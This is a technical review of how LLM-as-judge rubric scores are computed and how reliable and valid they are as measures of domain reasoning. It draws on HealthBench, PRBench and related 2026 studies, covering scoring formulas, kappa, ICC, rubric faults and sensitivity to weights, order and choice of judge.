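# Reliability and validity of LLM-as-judge scores for measuring domain reasoning

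## How a language model scores an answer against a rubric

In LLM-as-judge evaluation, one language model, the judge, grades answers written by another. Researchers use it for open-ended questions, where a good answer may run to several paragraphs and no answer key could list every acceptable wording. In medicine, law, finance and science, the judge usually works from a rubric, the full scoring standard for one question. A rubric lists criteria, which are statements that an answer either meets or does not meet, and gives each one a weight. Some rubrics also include a reference answer, an official or expert answer that the judge sees while grading. The judge's decision on each criterion is called a verdict, and the verdicts on an answer combine into a rubric score, normally between 0 and 1.

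HealthBench is a rubric benchmark for medical conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025. AI companies have begun to include it in their model cards as the core of their health testing, according to Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *HealthBench-Psych*. Whether a high score is a sign that a model reasons well about medicine depends on how the score is produced.

### The trouble with answer keys

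The simplest way to grade is exact match, in which a program compares the answer with a key, character by character. This works for multiple choice and for numbers but fails on free text, even if it is only a few words long.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, each with one checkable answer. Models that wrote "the entire limb" were marked wrong because the key read "entire_limb". On nine of the free-text questions, models were marked wrong 107 times even when they had been given the governing rule. A program that ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles changed only 25 of the 107 to correct, and most of the rest were paraphrases that needed a human reader. When Epstein made the nine questions multiple choice, the count fell to 16, though some of the drop may be because picking from a list is easier.

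In a larger study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models answer German medical flashcard questions and asked physicians to judge the answers. Exact match would have failed every answer to the questions where none of the models reproduced the reference wording, but the physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to those questions.

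Looser text comparison doesn't fix this. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) points out that an answer can share most of its words with the reference answer and still reverse cause and effect. A correct answer that is worded differently also scores badly. Some questions have many right answers with no words in common. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name three cities in Europe.

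Human graders can do all of this, but a large test gives them a lot to read. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 737 free-text questions, which would have required experts to read about 11,000 answers. The researchers used automatic measures instead, and applied a rubric-based judge to a subset of 350 questions to find out why answers failed.

In the line of work that began in 2023, LLM judges at first mostly picked the better of two answers or gave one answer a single overall grade (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). By 2025, benchmarks such as HealthBench had moved to expert-written rubrics with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, partly because preference rankings are coarse and hard to interpret, in the view of Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (*PRBench*, 2025).

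### HealthBench as the standard design

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, who may be a layperson or a health professional, and the model under test writes the reply. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations and that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, reports a median of 11 criteria per HealthBench rubric.

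*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the seven themes used to group the conversations: emergency referrals, seeking missing context, global health, health data tasks, fitting the language to the reader's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and response depth. Each criterion also carries one of five labels: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Two subsets are widely used: HealthBench Consensus, which has 3,671 conversations and draws on 34 criteria that several physicians validated, and HealthBench Hard, which has 1,000 conversations on which models did badly. Physicians also graded a large set of model answers against the consensus criteria, so researchers can compare a judge's grades with the physicians' grades.

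The standard judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grades each criterion in a separate request. In the prompt, which Flathers and colleagues reprint, the judge sees the whole conversation, ending with the answer, plus one criterion. It must return a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, but items listed after "such as", "for example" or "including" are not required. For instance, if a criterion asks the answer to mention gastrointestinal side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", an answer that mentions only cramps meets it.

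Many criteria describe faults. For these, the judge must decide whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good, so "false" is the favourable verdict. A concise answer, for example, gets "false" on the criterion "Is overly verbose". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 AI summaries from Google's search results, and 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

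That study had 41,180 criteria and so needed 41,180 separate requests. Putting the whole rubric into one request would require far fewer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who present *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of grading, raise the usual objection that a judge that sees all the criteria together tends to conflate them, so that a good impression on one point affects the verdict on the next. Separate verdicts also let a researcher find the criteria on which a judge is unreliable, which a single overall grade would not reveal.

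### The arithmetic, with an example

Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The rubric score of one answer is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The numerator is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points for faults. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, which is the most an answer could earn. In HealthBench and PRBench the weights run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. PRBench, which Scale AI built from 1,100 questions in law and finance, defines the weights for its expert authors. A weight of 8 to 10 is for a criterion the answer must meet to address the question, 4 to 7 is for one that materially improves the answer, and 1 to 3 is for extras. The negative weights mirror this scale.

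Here is an invented question. A tenant's lease lets her leave early on 60 days' written notice, accepts notice by email, and forbids her to set the deposit against rent. She emails her notice on 1 March and moves out on 31 March. Does she owe rent for April? (She does, because the notice runs until 30 April.) Suppose an expert writes five criteria, and three models answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
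|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the tenant owes rent for April | +10 | met | met | unmet |
| Works out that 60 days from 1 March end on 30 April | +6 | unmet | unmet | met |
| Explains that the lease accepts notice by email | +3 | met | met | met |
| Advises the tenant to keep a copy of the email | +2 | met | met | met |
| Tells the tenant to set the deposit against the rent | −8 | unmet | met | unmet |
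| Points, out of 21 | | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| Rubric score | | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Answer A meets the first, third and fourth criteria and scores 15/21 = 0.71. Answer B is the same except that it adds the bad advice about the deposit, which lowers its score to 7/21 = 0.33. Answer C misses only the +10 criterion. It does the date arithmetic correctly but either never tells the tenant whether she owes the money or wrongly tells her that she doesn't, and it still scores 11/21 = 0.52.

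Under PRBench's definition of a +10 criterion, answer C fails to address the question, but the scoring formula does not enforce this. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of scoring compensatory, meaning that points from other criteria can make up for a missing essential one and an answer does not have to reach any minimum. Their own benchmark gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. Compensatory scoring does limited harm when researchers compare finished models, but more when a developer uses the score as a training reward.

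To score a model, the tester averages $s$ over all $n$ questions and clips the result, which means replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1:

$$S = \text{clip}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j,\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

Only the lower limit can change a score, because no answer can earn more than all the positive points. For example, an answer to the tenancy question that meets only the deposit criterion scores −8/21 = −0.38 before the limit applies. Every question counts equally in the average, however long its rubric, and the rubrics in *Does the Citation Matter?* ranged from 2 to 48 criteria.

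A model's final score depends on whether its answer scores are averaged or clipped first. HealthBench's official scoring averages first, as both Flathers and colleagues and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describe. Autorubric's formula and the pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper instead clip each answer's score before averaging. If a model scores 0.71 on one question and −0.38 on another, averaging first gives 0.17, while clipping first gives 0.36 from the same verdicts. Under the official order, a model with a negative average receives a score of exactly zero. Flathers and colleagues report a score of 0.000 for the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo on 119 hard mental-health conversations, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.000. Its average was evidently below zero, but the clipped score doesn't show how far below. If each answer had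 been clipped separately, a single answer above zero would have made the final score positive.

Two scores reported as HealthBench results may come from different judges and grading prompts. The study of bilevel data selection lists GPT-4 as its judge, and its grading prompt is shorter and lacks the exception for "such as" lists. This doesn't invalidate the study's comparisons between its own models, which were all graded the same way, but its scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4.1 scores. The procedure is reproducible when the settings are held fixed. Flathers and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 conversations of HealthBench Hard with the original judge settings and got 0.157, compared with a published 0.16.

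### What the number might measure

Domain reasoning means drawing a justified conclusion from the facts of a case and the knowledge of a specialised field. Measurement theorists call it a construct, meaning a quality that a score is meant to capture but that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). A rubric score could reflect at least three different things, and the tenancy answers show the differences between them.

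An answer can be judged on whether its conclusion is correct, how much of the expected content appears anywhere in the text, and whether the conclusion follows from the facts and the law by sound steps. Answers A and B reach the correct conclusion, and answer C does not. Answer A leaves out the one calculation that supports its conclusion, so the model may have done the calculation without showing it, or it may have guessed. Answer C includes the calculation. The rubric ranks A above C, and a tenant who just wants to know whether to pay would probably agree, but someone studying reasoning might well prefer C.

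A rubric score is closest to a measure of coverage, because each verdict records only whether the answer contains some content. The conclusion is scored as one more piece of content, with a large weight. Reasoning counts only where the rubric's author wrote a criterion for a step, and even then the judge checks only that the step appears in the answer. A model that states "the notice period ends on 30 April" meets the second criterion whether or not it counted the days, unless the judge interprets "works out" strictly.

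Rubric writers can make the score depend more on reasoning by including criteria that assess it. PRBench's legal criteria include a category called "Application of Law to the Facts", which covers what the law requires or permits given the specific facts. One of its finance categories covers whether another professional could review and reproduce the work. Akyürek and colleagues found models reaching correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, a pattern that only such criteria can detect. None of HealthBench's five labels is specifically about reasoning, although an accuracy criterion may happen to test it.

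Generic content can raise a coverage score too. Zheng and colleagues separated the criteria that recur across their cases, such as disclaimers and clear communication, from criteria about the clinical content of a single case. Averaged over 11 models, answers met 60.2% of the recurring criteria and 38.8% of the case-specific ones. Two models with the same total score may therefore differ considerably in how much of the clinical content they got right.

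### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the run, the wording of the grading prompt, or the judge. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. This definition follows what *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls the inferential account, in which validity concerns the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation and use. A HealthBench score might be good evidence that a model covers what physicians expect but weak evidence that it can reason through an unfamiliar case.

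*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Random error shows up as different results when the same procedure is repeated. For example, a judge that passes every confident-sounding answer may give identical verdicts on every run and so look perfectly reliable, but its scores are not valid because they measure tone.

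*Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several forms of evidence for validity. A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important parts of the construct, so a legal rubric with no criterion on applying the law would lack it. Scores have convergent validity if they correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity if they do not correlate with measures of other things. If rubric scores in law correlated more strongly with answer length than with scores on other tests of legal reasoning, that would be evidence against their validity.

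### Three statistics for agreement

Researchers mostly check a judge by comparing its verdicts with expert labels, that is, verdicts from human specialists on the same answers and criteria. Take 100 such pairs of verdicts:

| | Expert: met | Expert: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Judge: unmet | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (60 + 20)/100 = 0.80, but a judge that returned "met" every time would agree with this expert on 65 of the 100 verdicts.

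Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of saying "met":

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge marks "met" 75% of the time and the expert 65%. By chance, both would mark "met" in 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875 of cases and "unmet" in 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, so $p_e$ = 0.575. With observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.575) = 0.53. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, as with the judge that always marks "met", and 1 means perfect agreement, so this judge is a little over halfway between the two.

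Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "unmet". The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of verdicts on which the judge and the expert both say "met", divided by the judge's total of "met" verdicts plus the expert's, which gives 120/(75 + 65) = 0.86. The same calculation for "unmet" gives 40/(25 + 35) = 0.67, so macro-F1 is 0.76. Because the two scores count equally, a judge can't do well by being right only about the more common verdict. The judge that always says "met" gets 0.79 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", so its macro-F1 is 0.39. Researchers working with HealthBench usually report macro-F1, while Philipp and colleagues rely mainly on kappa, and Akyürek and colleagues give both. The two measures are on different scales, so a judge with a macro-F1 of 0.76 isn't necessarily better than one with a kappa of 0.53. In this example, both figures describe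 the same 100 verdicts.

Neither figure shows the direction of the errors. This judge passed 15 of the 35 criteria that the expert failed, and failed only 5 of the 65 that the expert passed, so it is lenient. If the 15 and the 5 were swapped, the judge would be strict, but kappa would stay close to 0.53.

Kappa in this form and macro-F1 apply to verdicts. For rubric scores, which are numbers, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

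$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance between answers and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance that judges or repeated runs add to scores of the same answer. Several versions exist, which differ in what they count as error. Suppose one judge gives three answers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and a second judge gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The consistency version ignores the constant gap and equals 1. The absolute-agreement version for a single judge counts the gap as error and equals 0.89. The consistency version may be enough for ranking models, but a claim that a model passed a fixed mark needs the absolute-agreement version.

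The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the true scores of the tested answers vary. For a judge with an error variance of 0.01, the correlation is 0.80 when the true scores have a variance of 0.04, but 0.50 when they have a variance of 0.01.

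## How the choice of rubric changes the score

Kappa and the intraclass correlation measure how consistently judges apply a rubric, but they don't measure whether the rubric itself is sound. Two judges can agree on every verdict and still produce a misleading score if the rubric contains the wrong criteria or weights them badly.

### How experts write a rubric

For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers held a JD, the standard US law degree, or its equivalent elsewhere. The finance experts had a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years of experience. The professionals wrote 600 finance questions, 500 legal questions and 19,356 rubric criteria. They based the questions on their own work and on what clients ask them. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, with a median of 16 in finance and 17 in law.

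The expert who wrote a question also wrote its rubric. Each criterion had to be correct, test only one thing, contain all the information needed for grading, and be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. The whole rubric had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer without counting the same mistake twice. The expert weighted each criterion by choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range on a scale from −10 to +10. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, software checked for violations of these rules, and the team read a random sample.

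These rules still leave many choices to the rubric's author. One finance conversation is about how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without a forced sale of assets. Its rubric gives 10 points for defining the ratio correctly, 10 for at least three numerical warning signs, and 10 for naming all four steps on a list. Another treasury expert might have required only two warning signs, or given them 5 points. The four-step criterion also fits poorly with the rule that each criterion should test one thing, because an answer that names three of the steps earns nothing for them.

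At the end, experts who had not written the questions marked whether they agreed that each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. At that rate, a second expert would reject about one criterion in a typical rubric of 16.

The 93.9% figure shows that experts mostly accept the criteria they are shown, but not whether another expert would have written the same rubric. Reviewers could only accept or reject criteria, so they could not report missing ones, and they were not asked about the weights. Two lawyers could write quite different rubrics for the tenancy question and still approve every criterion in each other's. To measure how much the rubric's author affects the score, researchers would need to score the same answers with two rubrics, each written independently by a different expert.

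### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, by Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), presents RIFT, a taxonomy of faults in rubrics. RIFT is based on expert critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. GPT-5.2 grouped the first critiques into candidate types, and the experts revised these over four rounds, until they found no new types in further rubrics.

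| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A vague term has no objective standard | The summary is "clear" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | Invoice totals are "correct", with no totals supplied |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | Clear, accurate, concise and engaging, for 10 points |
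| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires | The task asks for a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The rubric is stricter than the task | Only one software library counts, though others would work |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackable | Padding earns full marks | Points for listing at least 10 advantages, relevant or not |
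| Misaligned | The rubric grades a different task | A haiku needs academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main one | 5 points for the file name, 1 for the recommendation |

The first three make verdicts harder to reproduce, so they are problems of reliability. The other six are problems of content validity.

Aich and colleagues then deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics to test whether measurements of a rubric's content could identify the fault. Half the rubrics came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The researchers introduced one fault at a time by deleting, merging, duplicating or rewriting between a quarter and three quarters of the criteria, which gave 720 damaged rubrics. GPT-5.5 measured 17 properties of each rubric before and after the damage.

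One of these properties is the average content validity ratio, a statistic from the 1970s. Each member of a panel of $N$ experts says whether a criterion is essential. If $n$ of them say yes, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The content validity ratio runs from −1, when no panelist considers the criterion essential, to +1, when all of them do. In this study, GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, with roles chosen to suit each task.

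A simple classifier that used the changes in the 17 measurements named the fault correctly for 75.0% of the rubrics with half their criteria damaged. Guessing would give 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and the rubric, was right in 56.7% of cases. The comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples and had the undamaged version of each rubric as a baseline. Claude saw one rubric at a time and also had to recognise 60 undamaged ones, of which it called only 18% sound. Someone checking a new rubric has no undamaged version to compare it with, so the 75.0% probably overstates how well the classifier would do in practice.

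Some measurements can also mislead. Merging criteria is one of the nine faults, yet it raised their average relevance because a merged criterion covers more of the task. The experiment shows that faults measurably change a rubric, but it did not grade any answers, so it does not show how many points a given fault adds to a score or takes away.

Aich and colleagues also compared the experts' original weights with the panel's ratings of how essential each criterion was. On average the two agreed weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.195. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that could be compared, the heavier weights tended to go to the criteria the panel rated less essential. The panel was GPT-5.5, so this is a disagreement between human experts and one model, and either could be wrong. Some of it may also be chance, because with five votes the ratio can take only six values.

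They also calculated how much of the score an answer keeps under compensatory scoring if it fails only the lowest-weighted criterion that the panel considers essential. On average, it keeps 95%. This is hard to avoid in a long rubric, since each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth 5% of the points.

### Rubrics written by models

Having a model write the rubric for every question would save experts a lot of time. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this approach in *Learning to Judge* with GER-Eval, a procedure in which a model writes its own criteria for a task and then applies them. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote five to eight criteria for each of four tasks.

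For answers to general instructions, several models produced only criteria that matched a human one. For biomedical summaries, the share of matching criteria ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the model and on whether it saw examples, and for news summaries it ranged from 20% to 80%. The paper's figures average about 68% for biomedical summaries and 55% for news, although it describes biomedicine as the hardest case. These percentages are rough, because one criterion in a set of six changes the share by 17 percentage points. They also don't count human criteria that the model left out, so a model that wrote a single matching criterion would score 100%.

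The weakness in biomedicine is clearer in the second half of the study, where the models applied criteria written by people. The models' scores correlated with human scores at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and general instructions, but below 0.3 for biomedical summaries.

GER-Eval's criteria apply to a whole task, such as coherence in summaries. HealthBench needs separate criteria for each conversation, and *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether a model can write them. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for HealthBench conversations, and a smaller Qwen model rated how closely each criterion matched the nearest one by a physician. The smaller model also rated how closely each physician's criterion matched the nearest one by Qwen3-14B, so the comparison caught criteria that Qwen3-14B left out as well as ones it made up. Given only instructions, Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics that shared little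 wording with the physicians' and matched them moderately in meaning. The match improved with the RubricRAG method, which also shows the model the rubrics of 20 similar conversations.

It is hard to say how bad a moderate match is without knowing how closely two physicians' rubrics would match each other. Qwen3-14B is a small model and GPT-4o is an old one, so current models may write better rubrics than those in either study.

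Dhole and Agichtein also tested how specific a rubric needs to be. Qwen judges scored pairs of answers, one by a physician and one deliberately bad. They used either no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared across many conversations, or the physicians' own rubric for that conversation. The judges were best at picking out the physician's answer when they used the conversation-specific rubrics. Coarser criteria often led to ties because both answers met the same ones. The task was probably easier than real grading, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions.

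### Changes in wording and order

Ideally, a rubric would give the same score however it is phrased or arranged. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade student essays, summaries and short texts generated from data, using each rubric in its original form, paraphrased, and with the order reversed. Agreement with human graders tended to shift more for methods that put the rubric directly into the prompt than for the researchers' own method, RULERS. The difference was smaller where the rubric was short and simple. The researchers describe changing the order of the criteria, but their example reverses the score levels, so it is unclear exactly what they reversed.

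In RULERS, a model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist used for every answer. The judge then marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes the text that supports the mark. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-graded examples converts the marks to the human scale. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. On student essays, RULERS reached 0.71, while asking GPT-4o-mini directly for a score gave 0.46.

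About a third of this improvement comes from the last step alone, since fitting the direct scores to the human scale in the same way raised their agreement to 0.54. The evidence for fixing the checklist in advance is weaker. Removing that step lowered agreement on all four sets of texts, but each time by less than two standard errors. A fixed checklist also keeps any faults in the rubric it is based on.

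The order in which a rubric lists its score descriptions can change which answer wins. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges on stories, news summaries and chatbot answers. It listed the descriptions of a five-point scale in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position preference would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

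When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also affected the scores. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 tests, and in the most extreme case it changed the criterion's average score by 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each prompt, once by their scores with the score descriptions in the usual order and once by their average scores over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Ties may account for some of these changes, because the judge gives whole-number scores. Two answers can easily share first place under a fixed order, but averages over ten orders rarely tie.

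HealthBench's standard procedure avoids the problem with the order of criteria because it gives the judge only one criterion at a time. Position may still affect yes-or-no verdicts. Five of the six judges had a stronger position preference with two options than with five, although those options were levels of quality, not "true" and "false". Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human scores that ten orders gave, whereas ten repeats of the same order gave only 8%.

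### Reversing the meaning of a criterion

Reversing a criterion's meaning while keeping the answer the same should normally change the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma 7B and 32.2% for answers written by Llama 3.1 8B.

These results come from one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but do not report how many were faulty.

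Qwen rarely marked both the original and reversed versions of a criterion as met. It marked both unmet in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. Marking both unmet is sometimes correct. If the original criterion is "recommends seeing a doctor within a day" and the reversed one is "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither. The verdict has to change only if the reversal is a strict negation, such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor within a day". Without knowing how many reversals were strict negations, we can't distinguish correct "unmet" verdicts from a bias toward marking criteria unmet.

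A second test changed the answer instead of the criterion. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen judged both. Qwen judged 37.7% of the 493 pairs correctly. In 17.8%, it passed the answer meant to violate the criterion and failed the one meant to meet it. Ambiguous reversals of the criterion can't explain these errors, but badly written answers could. Most likely, Qwen and Mistral-7B are both too weak for the task, so the percentages are a poor guide to how GPT-4.1 would perform. The test is worth repeating with stronger judges and strict negations.

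Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where chance is 0.5. One possible explanation is that the wording of a criterion sways the judge. Another is that the classifier learned to recognise which criteria are harder to meet.

### Changing the weights

Weights affect a score even when every verdict is correct. The table below shows new scores for the three answers to the tenancy question, using different weights but the same verdicts.

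| Version of the rubric | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Deposit fault (−8) becomes +8 for avoiding it | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Every weight is +1 or −1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Conclusion and date calculation swap weights | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

In the second row, the rubric has the same content as before. Answers A and C now earn 8 points for not giving the bad advice about the deposit, and the maximum rises from 21 to 29. All three scores go up, although nothing about the answers has changed. Akyürek and colleagues point out this effect and offer a formula that removes it. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive weights and $N$ the sum of the negative weights without their minus signs. The normalised score is

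$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i + N}{P + N}$$

For answer A under the original rubric, this formula gives (15 + 8)/(21 + 8) = 0.79, the same as in the second row. PRBench uses this formula to compare categories of criteria but uses the ordinary one for its headline scores.

The other two rows change the criteria's weights. With equal weights, A and C tie. If the expert gives the date calculation more weight than the conclusion, C wins.

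Weighting all rubric criteria equally can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. To fix this, they have a model compare the criteria two at a time and choose the more important one. The model sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times.

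The comparisons go into a table in which the entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ is more important than criterion $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it is less important, and 1 if neither is. The weights $w_i$ are the entries of the table's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. If the comparisons are consistent, $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$ for every pair. The model repeats the comparisons if they contradict each other too much, for example if it ranks the first criterion above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first.

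Suppose a rubric has three criteria, one each for the correct capital, the heading and the closing, and the model considers the first more important than the other two. With $\alpha = 3$, the first criterion counts three times as much as each of the others, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An answer with only the correct capital then beats one with only the heading and closing by 0.6 to 0.4. With $\alpha$ below 2, it would still lose. The method gets the order of importance from the model, but someone still has to choose $\alpha$. Yang and colleagues report that, on six benchmarks, their weights predicted which of two answers was better more accurately than equal weights did.

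Some evidence also suggests that weights matter little. In BankerToolBench, a benchmark of banking tasks, reweighting the criteria left the ranking of the models nearly unchanged, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.944. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For example, nine models form 36 pairs, and if one pair swaps places, tau is 35/36 − 1/36 = 0.944.

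### Why rankings can be stable when scores are not

These findings are compatible, because Yang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers, while BankerToolBench looked at whole models. For a single answer, one heavily weighted criterion can decide the result. A model's score is an average over many questions, so errors that raise it on some questions may be offset by errors that lower it on others. Strong models also tend to meet more criteria of every kind. If one model does better than another on both essential and minor criteria, it ranks higher however the criteria are weighted.

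Averaging does not remove an error that goes in the same direction on every question. A rubric that is lenient throughout raises every model's score but may leave their order unchanged, as in the second row of the tenancy table, where every score rose and the order was still A, C, B. Kendall's tau compares only the order, so a high value is no evidence that a model scoring 0.60 under one rubric would also score 0.60 under another reasonable rubric.

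A claim that fine-tuning raised a model's score by a certain amount requires the difference between the scores before and after training to be stable across rubrics, not just their ranking. A different rubric that adds the same amount to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, but a rubric can also stretch or shrink it. If answer B came from a model before fine-tuning and answer A from the same model afterwards, the gain would be 0.38 under the original rubric and 0.28 when the deposit fault becomes a positive criterion.

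Stable rankings are not enough to support the weaker claim that fine-tuning helped at all. When rankings change slightly, the models that swap places usually have similar scores, as a model and its fine-tuned version often do. Even with a tau of 0.944 across nine models, those two could have swapped places.

Weights can even decide whether there is a gain. For one question, let $d_i$ be the change in the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $i$. Before any clipping, the expected gain is

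$$G = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

If a model improves on every desirable criterion and commits no more faults than before, $G$ is positive whatever the weights, which affect only its size. If the model improves on some criteria and gets worse on others, the sign of $G$ can depend on the weights. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model 20 percentage points more likely to meet generic criteria, such as adding a disclaimer, and 5 points less likely to meet criteria about the facts of the case. If each group has half the weight, the score rises by 7.5 points. If the facts of the case have 90% of the weight, it falls by 2.5 points. A developer who reports a gain can publish the change for each group of criteria and check whether the total remains positive with other defensible weights.

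## How the choice of judge changes the score

Two judges using the same rubric may reach different verdicts on the same answer. Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree about how much this matters. In one, replacing cheap judges with expensive ones left the scores almost unchanged. In the other, no judge was best on every dataset, and a strong judge often changed which of two answers it chose when their order was reversed.

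### Twelve judges, nearly the same scores

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in eight subjects from chemistry to civics. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-tier Anthropic model, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before replying. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times, using the official answers and marking schemes where the exam boards had published them. Six configurations of two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded every answer once.

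Among the six cheap judges, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The remaining 4.2% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. The cheap judges gave average scores of 0.86 to 0.89 of full marks, and the stronger judges gave 0.85 to 0.87. Raising a judge's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed the average score it gave by less than 0.01, while raising Luna's effort when it wrote the answers increased their average score from 0.79 to 0.93.

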